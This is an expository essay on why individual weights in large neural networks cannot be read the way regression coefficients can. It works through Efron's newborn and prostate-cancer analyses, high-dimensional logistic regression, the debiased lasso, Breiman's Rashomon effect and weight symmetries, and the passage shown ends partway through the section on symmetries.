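# Why single parameters cannot be interpreted in very large models, and what is interpreted instead

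## What a regression coefficient means, and what that meaning requires

A statistical model is a formula containing numbers, called parameters, that an analyst fits to data by having a computer search for the values that bring the formula's output closest to that data. In regression, a family of models that dates from the early nineteenth century, most parameters are coefficients, each of which multiplies one named input variable, such as age or income. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences read coefficients as statements about the world. They attach a standard error to each one, which measures how far the estimate would typically move if they repeated the study on a fresh sample. Neural networks, the models behind chatbots and image recognition, are also formulas with fitted numbers, but a large one has billions of them, and a researcher usually learns nothing about language, images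 or anything else from looking at a single one.

### A coefficient from 812 newborns

Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, analysed the records of 812 very sick babies at an African hospital, of whom 605 lived and 207 died. For each baby he had eleven measurements from admission, among them gestational age, birthweight, breathing difficulty, mental status and the Apgar score, a rating of a newborn's condition in the first minutes of life. Because the outcome is a yes or a no, he used logistic regression, which models the odds of death. If p is the probability that a baby dies, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the model is

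log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₁x₁₁

where each x is a measurement and each β after the first is a coefficient. Efron rescaled every measurement to have mean 0 and variance 1, so one unit of x is one standard deviation of that measurement.

The coefficient for the Apgar score is −0.58, with a standard error of 0.11. Among babies who are alike on the other ten measurements, those with an Apgar score one standard deviation higher have log-odds of death lower by 0.58. Few people think in log-odds, so analysts usually exponentiate the coefficient. This gives an odds ratio of e^−0.58, or about 0.56, which means the odds of death are 44 per cent lower. Going two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 0.45 to 0.69 for the odds ratio. The fitted probability of death is about 17.5 per cent for a baby who is average on every measurement, and about 10.6 per cent for one whose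 Apgar score is one standard deviation higher but who is otherwise the same.

In the clinical study behind the data, *Derivation and validation of a prognostic score for neonatal mortality in Ethiopia*, Mediratta, Amare and colleagues (2020) report that Apgar scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points at both one and five minutes after birth. One extra Apgar point therefore goes with odds of death about a third lower, which is a claim a nurse could understand and disagree with.

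The hospital supplied data on a second, smaller group of 246 babies from the following year, and Efron ran the same regression on it. The correlation between the two sets of eleven coefficients was 0.79. All six predictors that had been statistically significant in the first year kept their signs in the second, but their sizes changed considerably. The Apgar coefficient shrank from −0.58 to −0.27, and the one for mental status from 1.10 to 0.41. Efron prints no standard errors for the second year, but scaling the first year's by the amount of data suggests about 0.17 for Apgar. The gap would then be around one and a half standard errors, which chance alone could easily produce. Efron calls the two sets "reasonably similar", which seems fair.

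### Four requirements

The sentence about the Apgar score depends on several things that a textbook example lets a reader take for granted.

A coefficient must be identifiable, meaning that only one value of it is compatible with unlimited data. If analysts entered birthweight twice, in grams and in pounds, they could raise one coefficient and lower the other to compensate without changing any prediction, and they could not tell which pair was right, however many babies they studied. Logistic regression avoids this problem as long as no measurement is an exact combination of the others and no combination of them perfectly separates the babies who died from those who survived. Efron's model, with 812 babies and twelve numbers to fit, has a single best answer. In his contrasting example, a cancer study with 6,033 genes and 102 men, he can predict well but cannot attribute the result to particular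 genes.

The standard error must be valid. Software computes it from how sharply the fit worsens as the coefficient moves away from its best value, with a sharper drop giving a smaller standard error. This calculation is valid only if the babies are independent of one another, the formula has roughly the right shape, and the analyst chose the predictors without first looking at who died. Even the good case here doesn't fully meet the last condition. Efron says that he and the medical scientists cut an initial list of 81 predictors to eleven, partly by preliminary testing. The printed 0.11 doesn't account for that search, so it is probably somewhat too small. The second year's data are a better guide than the standard error to how far the estimate can be trusted.

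The sampling also needs care. Mediratta and colleagues ran a case-control study, comparing babies who died with babies who survived. Half of the babies in the second batch had died, against 26 per cent in the first, and the researchers could not explain why. Logistic regression handles this better than most methods because, if selection depends only on the outcome, an excess of deaths changes only the constant β₀. But the researchers warn that they did not pick the surviving babies at random, which could bias the result in ways that standard errors don't measure.

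A coefficient is meaningful only if "holding the other inputs fixed" describes something possible. The birthweight coefficient meets this condition in Gondar because, although birthweight and gestational age rise together, babies of the same gestational age differed in size. The first batch contained 263 babies who were small for their gestational age, 502 of appropriate size and 45 who were large. There is less basis for such a comparison with the Apgar score. Clinicians score it partly from pulse and breathing, and Mediratta and colleagues think that babies with low scores probably also had altered mental status, which is another predictor in Efron's regression. Babies with the same mental status and very different Apgar scores may therefore be uncommon.

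Each coefficient is defined relative to the other inputs in the model, so adding or removing an input changes what the remaining coefficients mean. Mediratta and colleagues left the Apgar score out of their published model because more than 15 per cent of the values were missing, and the model predicted deaths about as well without it.

Last, the number must refer to something outside the fitted model. Efron describes traditional regression as an attempt to see a "surface" through noise. The surface is the true expected outcome for every combination of inputs, and it would exist if nobody had ever run a regression. A coefficient is an estimate of its slope in one direction. Many statisticians now call such a target the estimand: the quantity that an analysis sets out to learn, which the analyst defines before choosing any model. This is why the second year matters so much. An accident of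 the fitting procedure would have no reason to turn up again in new babies, and a fact about sick newborns in Gondar would. (It need not be a causal fact. Nothing here shows that raising a baby's Apgar score by some treatment would cut its risk by the same amount.)

### From coefficients to weights

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) follows an imaginary researcher from a regression to a neural network, both fitted to the school records of Portuguese students. She begins by predicting mathematics grades, on a scale of 0 to 20, from grades in Portuguese. Her fitted line is 10.46 + 0.77x, where x is the Portuguese grade minus the average Portuguese grade. Both coefficients are easy to interpret. The 10.46 is the predicted mathematics grade of a student who is average in Portuguese, and the 0.77 is the strength of the association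 between the two grades, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91.

She then fits a network with three layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by a grid of fitted numbers (a matrix), adds a fitted constant to each result, and passes each result through a simple function. The entries of the matrix are the weights. In her network the simple function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero. The numbers that come out of a layer are activations, and they go into the next layer as its inputs. Written out, with σ for the simple function, W for the weights and b for the constants, the whole network is

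m(x) = σ₃(W₃ σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

Her average squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9. The comparison slightly favors the network, since it uses all the available student attributes and the line used only one. Still, she now predicts much better, but no entry of W₁, W₂ or W₃ corresponds to the 0.77.

The difference is one of position. A coefficient multiplies a named variable and goes straight into the prediction. A weight in the second or third layer multiplies an activation, which is a mixture of all the inputs and has no name. Weights in the first layer do multiply named inputs, but their effect on the output passes through everything downstream. A network with one input and one hidden unit is enough to show it. Let the output be v · max(0, w · x). At x = 1 with v = 2, raising w from 1 to 3 raises the output from 2 to 6. With v = −2 the same change lowers the output from −2 to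 −6. At x = −1 the unit is off, and the change does nothing at all. Whether a large w is good news for the student depends on v and on which student it is. (Tripling w and dividing v by three would also leave every output as it was, so different weights can compute the same function.)

Large language models are further still from the regression. Nearly all of them use an architecture called the transformer, which Ji, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, lay out for readers trained in regression. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, meaning a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms the vectors, and at the end the model gives a probability for every token that might come next. Each layer has two main parts. In the attention part, fitted matrices turn the vectors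 into queries, keys and values. The model compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value it adds in:

o = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

The α's are often called attention weights, which is misleading because they are activations. The model computes them afresh for each text, and only the matrices that produce them are parameters. The second part is a feed-forward network with two weight matrices of its own, much like the student example. A transformer has no column labelled "Apgar score". Even the lowest matrices multiply vectors whose entries were learned in training, so neither the input nor the output of a weight is a named variable.

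The condition "holding the others fixed" is also hard to meet for the activations in a layer, because they all come from the same text. Changing the text to change one activation changes many others too. A researcher can alter one activation directly, but this may put the network in a state that no text would produce.

### The argument from failed requirements

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case against reading single weights runs as follows.

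1. A single fitted number can serve as a statement about the world, with a margin of error, only if the data fix its value, its standard error is valid, "holding the other inputs fixed" describes something possible, and the number refers to something outside the fitted model.
2. The individual weights of large neural networks generally fail one or more of these requirements.
3. Researchers can compute other quantities from a network, and some of those might meet the requirements.
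4. Anyone who wants to interpret a large network should therefore choose one of those quantities as the target.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, in which the word "generally" allows exceptions. The third premise is unsupported until someone produces a quantity and checks it.

Freiesleben and colleagues give the clearest published version of this argument, though they base it almost entirely on whether the model's parts refer to something outside it. They call a model elementwise representational if every one of its variables, relations and parameters stands for something in the phenomenon. Researchers can draw scientific inferences from such a model by inspecting its parts. Machine-learning models are generally not of this kind, but that does not rule out inference from them. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a machine-learning model represents the phenomenon only as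 a whole, and that researchers should use the whole model to answer their questions. Efron similarly remarks in passing that the millions of parameters in deep learning relate "to the algorithm rather than to data generation".

Some researchers hope instead that closer study will show that the parts do have meanings. Against this, Freiesleben and colleagues cite a single unit in an image-recognition network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. They add that altering a unit that seems to represent a concept often doesn't change the prediction in the way the concept would suggest, though they concede that there are exceptions in image-generating networks. They conclude that analysing single elements will be "a hopeless enterprise", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. A unit that responds to three things is unlikely to represent one concept, but another way of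 dividing up the network might work better.

### Su's case for statistics

Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues more broadly in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (2025, revised January 2026) that language models are black boxes and will probably remain so. He concludes that studying them statistically is often the most practical approach, and perhaps the only one.

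He gives two main reasons. The first is that intricate components interact across billions to nearly trillions of parameters, and both theory and experience suggest that good performance requires this scale. The second is that no single design is the correct one. Transformers work well, but so do simplified and mixed versions of them and some architectures without attention, and several different training algorithms also work. He also conjectures that developers keep changing the best models faster than theorists can explain them, so whichever model is the state of the art will be one that nobody yet understands.

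Su comes closest to this question late in the paper, where he writes that the parameters "lack straightforward interpretation". He offers no proof and hardly needs one for his purposes. He does not claim that no weight could ever have a meaning, or that the data leave the weights of a given network undetermined. His point about non-uniqueness concerns designs and training methods, not different sets of weights that compute the same function. He does not dismiss research into the internal mechanisms of networks, though he says in a footnote that it takes a lot of computation and often yields local or partial insights. He does not expect a single grand theory from statistics either.

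Scale seems to me the weaker of Su's two grounds, at least as an argument about single numbers. Efron describes a genetic study of 15,358 people in which researchers ran a separate regression for each of about a million places on the genome. Each coefficient had a meaning because its regression had one named input. A network's size makes a complete account of it impractical, which is mainly what Su wants to show, but only entanglement makes a single number uninterpretable. The variety of workable designs is the stronger ground. If quite different architectures predict text about equally well, a researcher has little reason to treat the internal arrangement of any one of them as the structure of language.

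What Su recommends in place of first-principles theory is telling. He wants researchers to fit small models to the large one's behaviour, and one of his examples is a formula for the error a language model reaches in training:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters in the language model, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and the other five symbols on the right are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. E is the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model could remove. So this equation, which models the language model, has a parameter that refers to something outside the equation, as a regression coefficient does.

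### Three kinds of replacement

Researchers who have stopped interpreting single weights interpret three kinds of target instead. The most direct is functional behaviour, meaning what a network outputs for given inputs. Two networks with no weights in common can behave identically, and anyone can compare their outputs without examining their weights.

An average effect is a narrower quantity, the mean change in an outcome or an output when one input changes, taken over a stated population of inputs. It is the closest substitute for the old coefficient. Freiesleben and colleagues compute something similar for the student grades. They average the network's predictions over students who share a Portuguese grade and plot the resulting curve, which shows a strong dependence only between grades 8 and 17. They can put error bands around the curve, and these are wide outside that range, where there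 are few students. But the full bands assume that the training procedure would find the right answer on average over many training sets, which they admit nobody can test. Like the coefficient of 0.77, the curve also describes only an association.

The third kind is a structured summary, which describes a network by parts or measures built from many weights or activations. Examples include a direction in the activations that tracks a recognisable property of the text, a group of weights that carries out one step of a calculation, and a single number computed from whole matrices. This kind stays closest to the original aim of interpreting the model's internals directly. It also has the same problem as the grams and pounds, since two analysts might divide the same network into different parts and reproduce its outputs equally well.

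## A cancer study with 6,033 genes and 102 men

Analysts can agree on every prediction of a model and still disagree about its parts, in ordinary regression as well as in neural networks. This is unavoidable when there are more predictors than cases, as there often are in genetics. Efron contrasts the newborn data with a prostate cancer study in which researchers measured the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 with the disease and 50 without. The newborn regression had about 68 babies for each parameter, whereas this study has 59 genes for each man.

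### Near-perfect prediction without important genes

Efron first used a random forest to try to predict which men had cancer. A random forest combines hundreds of decision trees by majority vote. A tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain gene's activity is above some threshold, and then predicts the most common outcome in the group where a case ends up. Each tree learns from a different random resample of the cases, and at each question it can choose only from a small random selection of the predictors.

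Efron split the men at random into a training set and a test set, each with 26 patients and 25 healthy men. The forest misclassified one man in the test set, an error rate of 2 per cent. This was slightly lucky, since the most common result over 100 random splits was two errors, and Efron puts the error rate at 3.7 per cent. A neural network with 780,736 parameters made seven or eight errors on the original split.

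That might be enough for a doctor, but a cancer researcher would want to know which genes are responsible. The software scores each gene's importance by adding up how much the gene improved the sorting each time a tree used it. Only 348 genes scored above zero, and gene 1031 scored highest. Efron deleted that gene from the data and trained the forest again, then did the same with the top five, the top ten and so on, until he had removed all 348. The new forest used 364 other genes, so he deleted those as well.

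| Genes removed | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 348 | 712 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among 51 test men | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The forest predicted about as well without any of the genes it had originally used. The importance scores accurately record how one forest sorted these men, but a gene with a high score may be unnecessary for prediction and may have no role in the disease. Efron concludes that many genes are weakly correlated with prostate cancer and that many different combinations of them can predict it. The table is also consistent with a simpler biological explanation, in which a few genes have a role in the disease and the activity of hundreds of others rises and falls with theirs. Deleting those few would still leave many genes that could be used for prediction. The deletions alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

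### Why prediction can succeed where attribution fails

Efron argues mathematically that this gap between prediction and attribution, which means deciding which individual predictors matter, is to be expected. Suppose there are N₀ useless genes, whose average activity is the same in patients and healthy men, and N₁ useful ones, whose average activity differs by the same modest amount for each gene. All the genes vary independently. From the training data, the analyst computes a z-value for each gene, which measures the difference in its activity between the two groups. The z-value has a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for a useless gene and Δ for a useful one.

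To predict whether a new person is sick, the analyst adds up the person's gene measurements, giving more weight to genes that look more useful. The useful genes all push this total in the right direction, so their contribution grows in proportion to N₁. The useless genes push it at random and mostly cancel out, so the noise they add grows only as the square root of N₀. The accuracy of the prediction depends on the ratio R of signal to noise, and Efron shows that, for large numbers of genes,

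R² ≈ (N₁²/N₀) × I

where I depends on Δ and the number of people but not on the number of genes. The chance of a wrong prediction is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −R. If N₁ is a fixed multiple of √N₀, this chance stays the same however many genes there are. If N₁ grows more slowly than that, prediction eventually becomes no better than tossing a coin.

Attribution is harder because cancellation doesn't help with a single gene. The analyst sees one z-value and has to judge whether the gene is among the N₁ or the N₀. By Bayes' rule,

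P(useful | z) = N₁f₁(z) / (N₁f₁(z) + N₀f₀(z))

where f₀ and f₁ are the bell curves for useless and useful genes. Take Δ = 2 and a gene with a z-value of 3, which would look impressive in isolation. With 100 useful genes among 10,000 useless ones, the probability that this gene is useful is about 35 per cent. With 1,000 among a million it is about 5 per cent. Yet N₁²/N₀ equals 1 in both cases, so prediction is equally accurate. To keep the 35 per cent from falling, N₁ would have to grow in proportion to N₀, which means 10,000 useful genes in the larger study.

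The argument assumes that genes vary independently and have equal, modest effects, and real genes don't fit these assumptions neatly. A gene with a very large effect would stand out however many others were measured. Efron did find some candidates when he dropped the joint model and analysed each gene separately. He used each gene's z-value and the spread of all 6,033 z-values to estimate the probability that the gene was useless. For 29 genes that probability was 20 per cent or less, so on average fewer than six of them should be false alarms. But these analyses compare patients with healthy men one gene at a time, without holding any other gene fixed. A gene's number therefore doesn't mean the same thing as the Apgar coefficient in the newborn regression, and a gene could be on the list only because it is correlated with one that matters.

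### Splitting the men by patient number

The forest's 2 per cent error rate came from a random split of the men, and it rose to 24 per cent when Efron split them by ID number. He retrained the forest on the 26 patients and 25 healthy men with the lowest numbers, and it made 12 errors on the other 51 men. Boosting, which adds up many very small trees, made two errors on the random split and 14 on this one.

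He tentatively suggests that the researchers enrolled the men roughly in order of their ID numbers and that their methods changed slightly over time. He found some sign of a trend with ID number among the healthy men but none among the patients. To show how this could happen, he simulated a study in which 400 people arrive one a day, alternating between a treatment group and a control group. Each of 200 genes differs between the groups only during occasional 30-day episodes, in a random direction. A forest tested on randomly chosen days had an error rate of 19 per cent, because it had learned from neighbouring days in the same episodes. When he tested it on the last 80 days, the rate was about 45 per cent.

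If something similar happened in the cancer study, some of the 712 deleted genes may have been useful only for recognising men whom the laboratory processed at about the same time. Efron says he would worry about recommending the original rule to a friend concerned about prostate cancer. The newborn regression was more stable, with an error rate of 20 per cent in the first year and 22 per cent in the second. So moving from parameters to predictions does not by itself give a researcher a lasting result. An error rate, too, applies to a particular population of cases, and researchers who estimate it by splitting their data at random assume that future patients will resemble the present ones.

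### What one observation can settle

A random forest has no coefficients, and a linear regression on the same data would not give each gene a unique one. Because there are more genes than men, infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the data equally well. The smallest example has two predictors and one case, with x = (1, 1), outcome y = 2 and the model y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. The coefficients (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit perfectly. In the first set only x₁ matters, in the second only x₂, and in the third they matter equally. All three sets predict 4 for a new case at (2, 2), but for a new case at (1, 0) they predict 2, 0 and 1.

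In general, let X be the matrix with one row for each case and one column for each predictor. A list of coefficients β fits the data exactly if Xβ = y. Let v be any list of numbers for which Xv = 0, such as (1, −1) in the small example. Then β + v fits too, because X(β + v) = Xβ + Xv = y. With 102 men and 6,033 genes, there are at least 6,033 − 102 = 5,931 independent directions like v, and an analyst can move the coefficients any distance along them without changing any fitted value. Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression*, state the same fact in terms of the matrix XᵀX. The textbook formula for least squares, β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, requires the inverse of that matrix, which does not exist when predictors outnumber cases.

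One popular way to choose among the perfect fits is to take the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, called the minimum-norm solution. When the rows of X are independent it is

β = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

In the small example this gives (1, 1), whose squares add up to 2, against 4 for each of the others. Efron mentions that some algorithms, if run long after they fit the training data perfectly, should arrive at this solution in a least-squares problem. It is a reasonable choice and often predicts well, but it is unique only because of the analyst's rule. Suppose x₂ is a length and the analyst records it in millimetres instead of centimetres. The case becomes (1, 10), and the minimum-norm coefficients are now about 0.02 and 0.20. This change of units alone lowers the prediction for a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 from 1 to 0.02. In ordinary regression with enough data, by contrast, the coefficients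 adjust to a change of units and the predictions stay the same.

The data still determine some combinations of the coefficients. A weighted sum a₁β₁ + a₂β₂ + … has the same value in every perfect fit exactly when the vector of weights a is itself a weighted sum of the rows of X. Two perfect fits differ by some v with Xv = 0. Each row of X multiplied by v gives zero, so any weighted sum of the rows does too, and both fits give the same value. If a is not a weighted sum of the rows, it has a nonzero part perpendicular to all of them, and adding that part to β changes the value but not the fit. In the small example, the data determine β₁ + β₂, which is 2, and any multiple of it. The three versions therefore gave the same prediction at (2, 2), which is twice the observed row, but different predictions at (1, 0), which is not a multiple of it.

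A single coefficient can be estimated only if no weighted sum of the other predictors reproduces its predictor exactly. In the cancer study such a sum almost certainly exists for every gene, since 102 other genes with linearly independent patterns are enough to match any list of 102 numbers. The data therefore can't show the effect of changing one gene while holding the others fixed, because once the others are fixed, that gene can't vary. The analyst also can't compute a standard error in the usual way, since a perfect fit leaves no residuals from which to estimate the noise.

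### Wrong standard errors with 4,000 cases

Having more cases than predictors solves the problem of uniqueness, but the standard errors may still be wrong. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, tested the common advice that logistic regression is reasonably safe with five or ten cases per predictor. They simulated data with 4,000 cases and 800 predictors, or five cases per predictor. The predictors were independent and normally distributed. They scaled the true coefficients so that the log-odds had a variance of 5, which puts the true probability between about 1 and 99 per cent for 95 per cent of the cases. The outcomes were therefore partly predictable. Because the data were simulated, they could compare each estimated coefficient with its true value.

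On average, the estimates were 1.499 times the true coefficients, whether those were positive or negative. This makes the fitted model's predicted probabilities too extreme. A case with true log-odds of 2 has a probability of about 88 per cent, but inflating the log-odds by half raises this to 95 per cent.

The estimates also varied more than the textbook formula predicts. In another run of the simulation, Sur and Candès set half the coefficients to zero and redrew the data 10,000 times. The estimates of the zero coefficients had a standard deviation of about 4.75, while the textbook formula gives 2.66. For a typical one of these coefficients, the statistical software R reported standard errors somewhat larger than 2.66 but always below 4.5. As a result, 10.77 per cent of the p-values for predictors with no effect fell below 5 per cent. With 400 such predictors, a researcher would expect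 about 43 false discoveries instead of 20. The distortion gets worse at stricter thresholds, and p-values below 0.01 per cent were nearly 14 times as common as they should have been.

These coefficients were identifiable and referred to something real, so the only requirement that failed was a valid standard error. Sur and Candès corrected this by deriving equations that predict both the inflation and the extra spread from the ratio of predictors to cases and the overall strength of the signal. With ten cases per predictor and the signal strength known, their corrected test gave p-values below 0.05 in 5.01 per cent of tests. In practice the signal strength has to be estimated, and Sur and Candès suggest doing this by taking smaller and smaller subsets of the cases until some weighted sum of the predictors separates the two outcomes perfectly. The subset size at which this happens depends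 on the signal strength.

Logistic regression also breaks down under perfect separation, because the fit keeps improving as the coefficients grow, so there is no best estimate. Candès and Sur (2020), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, prove that in large problems with normally distributed predictors, the best estimate stops existing abruptly as the number of cases per predictor falls. With no signal, the threshold is two cases per predictor, and a stronger signal raises it. The cancer study, with 102 men and 6,033 genes, is far below this threshold.

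The original theory assumed independent predictors, which are rare in real data. *The asymptotic distribution of the MLE in high-dimensional logistic models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2022) extended it to normally distributed predictors with any pattern of correlation. Again, each estimate centres on the true coefficient times a common factor. This bias is mild because it preserves the relative sizes of the coefficients on average. It also disappears as the number of cases per predictor grows, so it has little effect on the newborn regression.

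### The debiased lasso and what it assumes

Statisticians do have a way to put confidence intervals on individual coefficients when predictors outnumber cases. The price is an assumption about the world, namely that most of the coefficients are zero or, in the usual term, that the model is sparse. The starting point is the lasso, which chooses the coefficients θ that minimise

(1/2n)‖Y − Xθ‖² + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θₚ|)

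The left-hand term is the squared error and the right-hand term is a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero and shrinks the rest. This makes the lasso useful for picking a few predictors, but the shrinkage biases the estimates, and no simple formula describes how they vary from sample to sample.

Javanmard and Montanari correct the bias by adding back part of what the lasso left unexplained. Their debiased estimate is

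θᵘ = θ̂ + (1/n) M Xᵀ(Y − Xθ̂)

Here θ̂ is the lasso estimate and Y − Xθ̂ is the list of residuals. If the lasso has shrunk a coefficient too far, the residuals will still be correlated with its predictor, and Xᵀ(Y − Xθ̂) measures that correlation. But predictors are also correlated with one another, so the remaining correlation may come from another predictor's coefficient. The matrix M separates these effects. The computer chooses each row of M to add the least variance while keeping the interference from every other predictor below a set limit. (With plenty of cases, M could be the inverse of XᵀX/n, and the formula would reduce to ordinary least squares.) The corrected estimate is approximately normal around the true coefficient, so the analyst can report an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side, much as for the newborns.

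This works only if the remaining bias is small compared with the standard error. The bias is of order s log(p)/n, where s is the number of truly non-zero coefficients, p is the number of predictors and n is the number of cases. The standard error is of order 1/√n, so s must be much smaller than √n/log p. Estimating the coefficients well overall only requires s to be much smaller than n/log p.

For the cancer study, √102/log 6,033 is about 1.2. Taken literally, this means that the number of genes with an effect would have to be much smaller than one. This is only a rough guide to the scale, because the theory describes what happens as samples grow, leaves out constants and in this form applies to linear regression. If only the 29 genes that Efron found mattered, the study would need far more than 60,000 men by the same calculation.

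Javanmard and Montanari left open whether a better method could work with less sparsity. *Debiasing the Lasso under Weaker Tail Assumptions* (2026) cites an argument that a limit close to theirs is necessary even for normally distributed predictors, when the correlations between predictors are unknown. Smith (2026), in *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression*, repeated some of the original simulations and found that the intervals covered the true values reliably and that false positives stayed under control. A rival version of the method detected weak effects better in idealised settings, while the original handled complicated correlations better.

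Whether sparsity holds for prostate cancer is a biological question. Efron says sparsity is "not at all the message" of his gene deletions, although a few real causes, with many other genes that can substitute for them in prediction, would produce a similar table. Sparsity alone doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In the example with one observation, the lasso penalty is the same for (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), so it doesn't determine which to choose. The theory excludes such cases by also assuming that no small group of predictors comes too close to duplicating the others.

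### Breiman's equally good models

So far the difficulties have come from having too many predictors for the number of cases. Breiman (2001) argued in *Statistical Modeling* that a similar ambiguity affects models of ordinary size. He thought his colleagues were far too ready to believe in their coefficients. He estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians began by assuming a formula for how nature produces the data, then fitted its parameters and reported them as findings about nature. He objected that such findings are about the model's mechanism, and that they may be wrong if the model imitates nature poorly.

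He thinks that checking the fit cannot establish which model is right. In a simulated regression with seven dimensions, he made the true relationship less and less linear, and the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. So two statisticians can fit different models to the same data and reach different conclusions, even though both models pass all the usual checks.

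He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime agree on the facts but tell very different stories. His main example is a regression that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and typically many of the resulting equations have a squared error within 1 per cent of the lowest. He gives three such equations as examples. The only variable that appears in more than one is x₈, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

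Decision trees are no more stable. Breiman found that removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also fitted a small neural network 100 times to simple data with three input variables, starting each time from different small random weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct minima, sets of weights that no small adjustment could improve. Each minimum gave a different picture of the data, with about the same test error.

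The network result is the most relevant to large models because, with only three inputs, a shortage of data is not the obvious explanation. However, Breiman reports it as a two-sentence anecdote and does not describe how he told the minima apart, so some of the 32 may have been the same function written with different weights.

In the regression example, the importance of a 1 per cent difference in squared error depends on the sample size. If the noise is normal, the better equation makes the data only about 1.6 times as likely with 100 cases, but more than a billion billion times as likely with 10,000. Near-ties between regressions therefore often result from too little data, and more data will break them, though it will not break an exact tie like the one between (2, 0) and (0, 2). Breiman could answer that all 140,000 equations being compared are wrong, including the best one.

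He recommended using whichever algorithm best predicts new cases, and only then trying to learn something from the result. Averaging many competing models is one way to reduce the ambiguity. In a study of toxic chemicals that he cites, an average of many four-variable logistic regressions was more accurate and more stable than a single one.

David Cox, a leading defender of mainstream statistics, wrote the main reply. Efron, who also replied at the time, quotes two of its points. The first is that formal models are often nearly essential for clear thinking. The second concerns Breiman's test of a good model, predictive accuracy on new cases. That test assumes the new cases resemble the old ones, and Cox observed that in much prediction they don't. His example is predicting how cutting the medical use of x-rays by 10 per cent would affect cancer rates in the United States. Two models that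 predict equally well under present conditions may give different answers to that question, much as (2, 0) and (0, 2) do for a case at (1, 0). Cox's point seems right, and the patient-number split shows the danger on a small scale. But it doesn't make individual coefficients interpretable, since a conventional regression chosen from 140,000 near-equals has the same difficulty with the x-ray question.

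In 2001 Efron commented that Breiman's paper looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". By 2020 he thought Breiman had been the more prescient of the two, though he still doubted that combinations of many weak predictors would last as scientific findings.

### A simple model among the many

Breiman also believed that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. In *Position: Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from his Rashomon effect. They argue that if many models predict equally well, some of them may be simple, and then a black box is unnecessary. Their argument is mainly about tabular data, which fits in a spreadsheet with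 named columns, and outcomes that are partly random.

The more good models there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is simple. As a rough calculation, suppose there are 1,000 simple models to try, and each has the same independent chance of being good as any other model. If one model in 10,000 is good, the chance of finding a good simple one is about 10 per cent. If one in 1,000 is good, the chance is about 63 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because real models are not independent draws. Noise also helps simple models, because it limits how accurate any model can be and so reduces how much a complicated model can outperform a simple one.

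Breiman's comparison of forests with single trees gives this some support. On 768 diabetes records with eight variables, the forest had an error rate of 24.2 per cent and a single tree 25.3 per cent, a difference too small to justify giving up a readable model. On images of letters reduced to 16 measurements, the forest did far better, at 3.4 per cent against 12.4. But the forest also did much better on a small table of 214 glass samples, at 22.0 per cent against 30.4, although both methods made many errors there. So a noisy table does not guarantee that a simple model will be good enough, and an ordinary decision tree is not necessarily the best simple model.

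Even where the argument succeeds, a simple model's coefficients may not show which variables matter. Breiman's three equations with five variables were simple, and they disagreed about this. A simple model does let a doctor see how it reached a prediction and object if the reasoning is foolish, and Rudin and colleagues add that having many good models lets people choose one that meets other demands, such as fairness, without losing accuracy. They also see the Rashomon effect as a route to more reliable measures of a variable's importance. A natural way to get such measures is to report what all the good models have in common. With one observation at (1, 1) and an outcome of 2, that would mean reporting that β₁ and β₂ add up to 2, without giving a value for either.

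## Different weights that compute the same function

The cancer study had too few men to determine its coefficients, but a large enough study could in principle have done so. In neural networks, some ambiguity remains however much data there is, because two networks with different weights can give the same output for every possible input. Researchers call a change to the weights a symmetry if it leaves every output the same.

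### Rescaling and reordering hidden units

The one-unit ReLU network described earlier has the output v · max(0, wx), where w is the input weight and v the output weight. Setting w = 2 and v = 3 gives the same output as w = 6 and v = 1 for every input. An input of 1, for example, produces 6 in both cases. The outputs match because max(0, cwx) equals c · max(0, wx) for any positive c, so multiplying w by c and dividing v by c changes nothing. An input weight of 0.001 with an output weight of 6,000 also gives the same function. The function determines only the product of the two weights and the sign of each.

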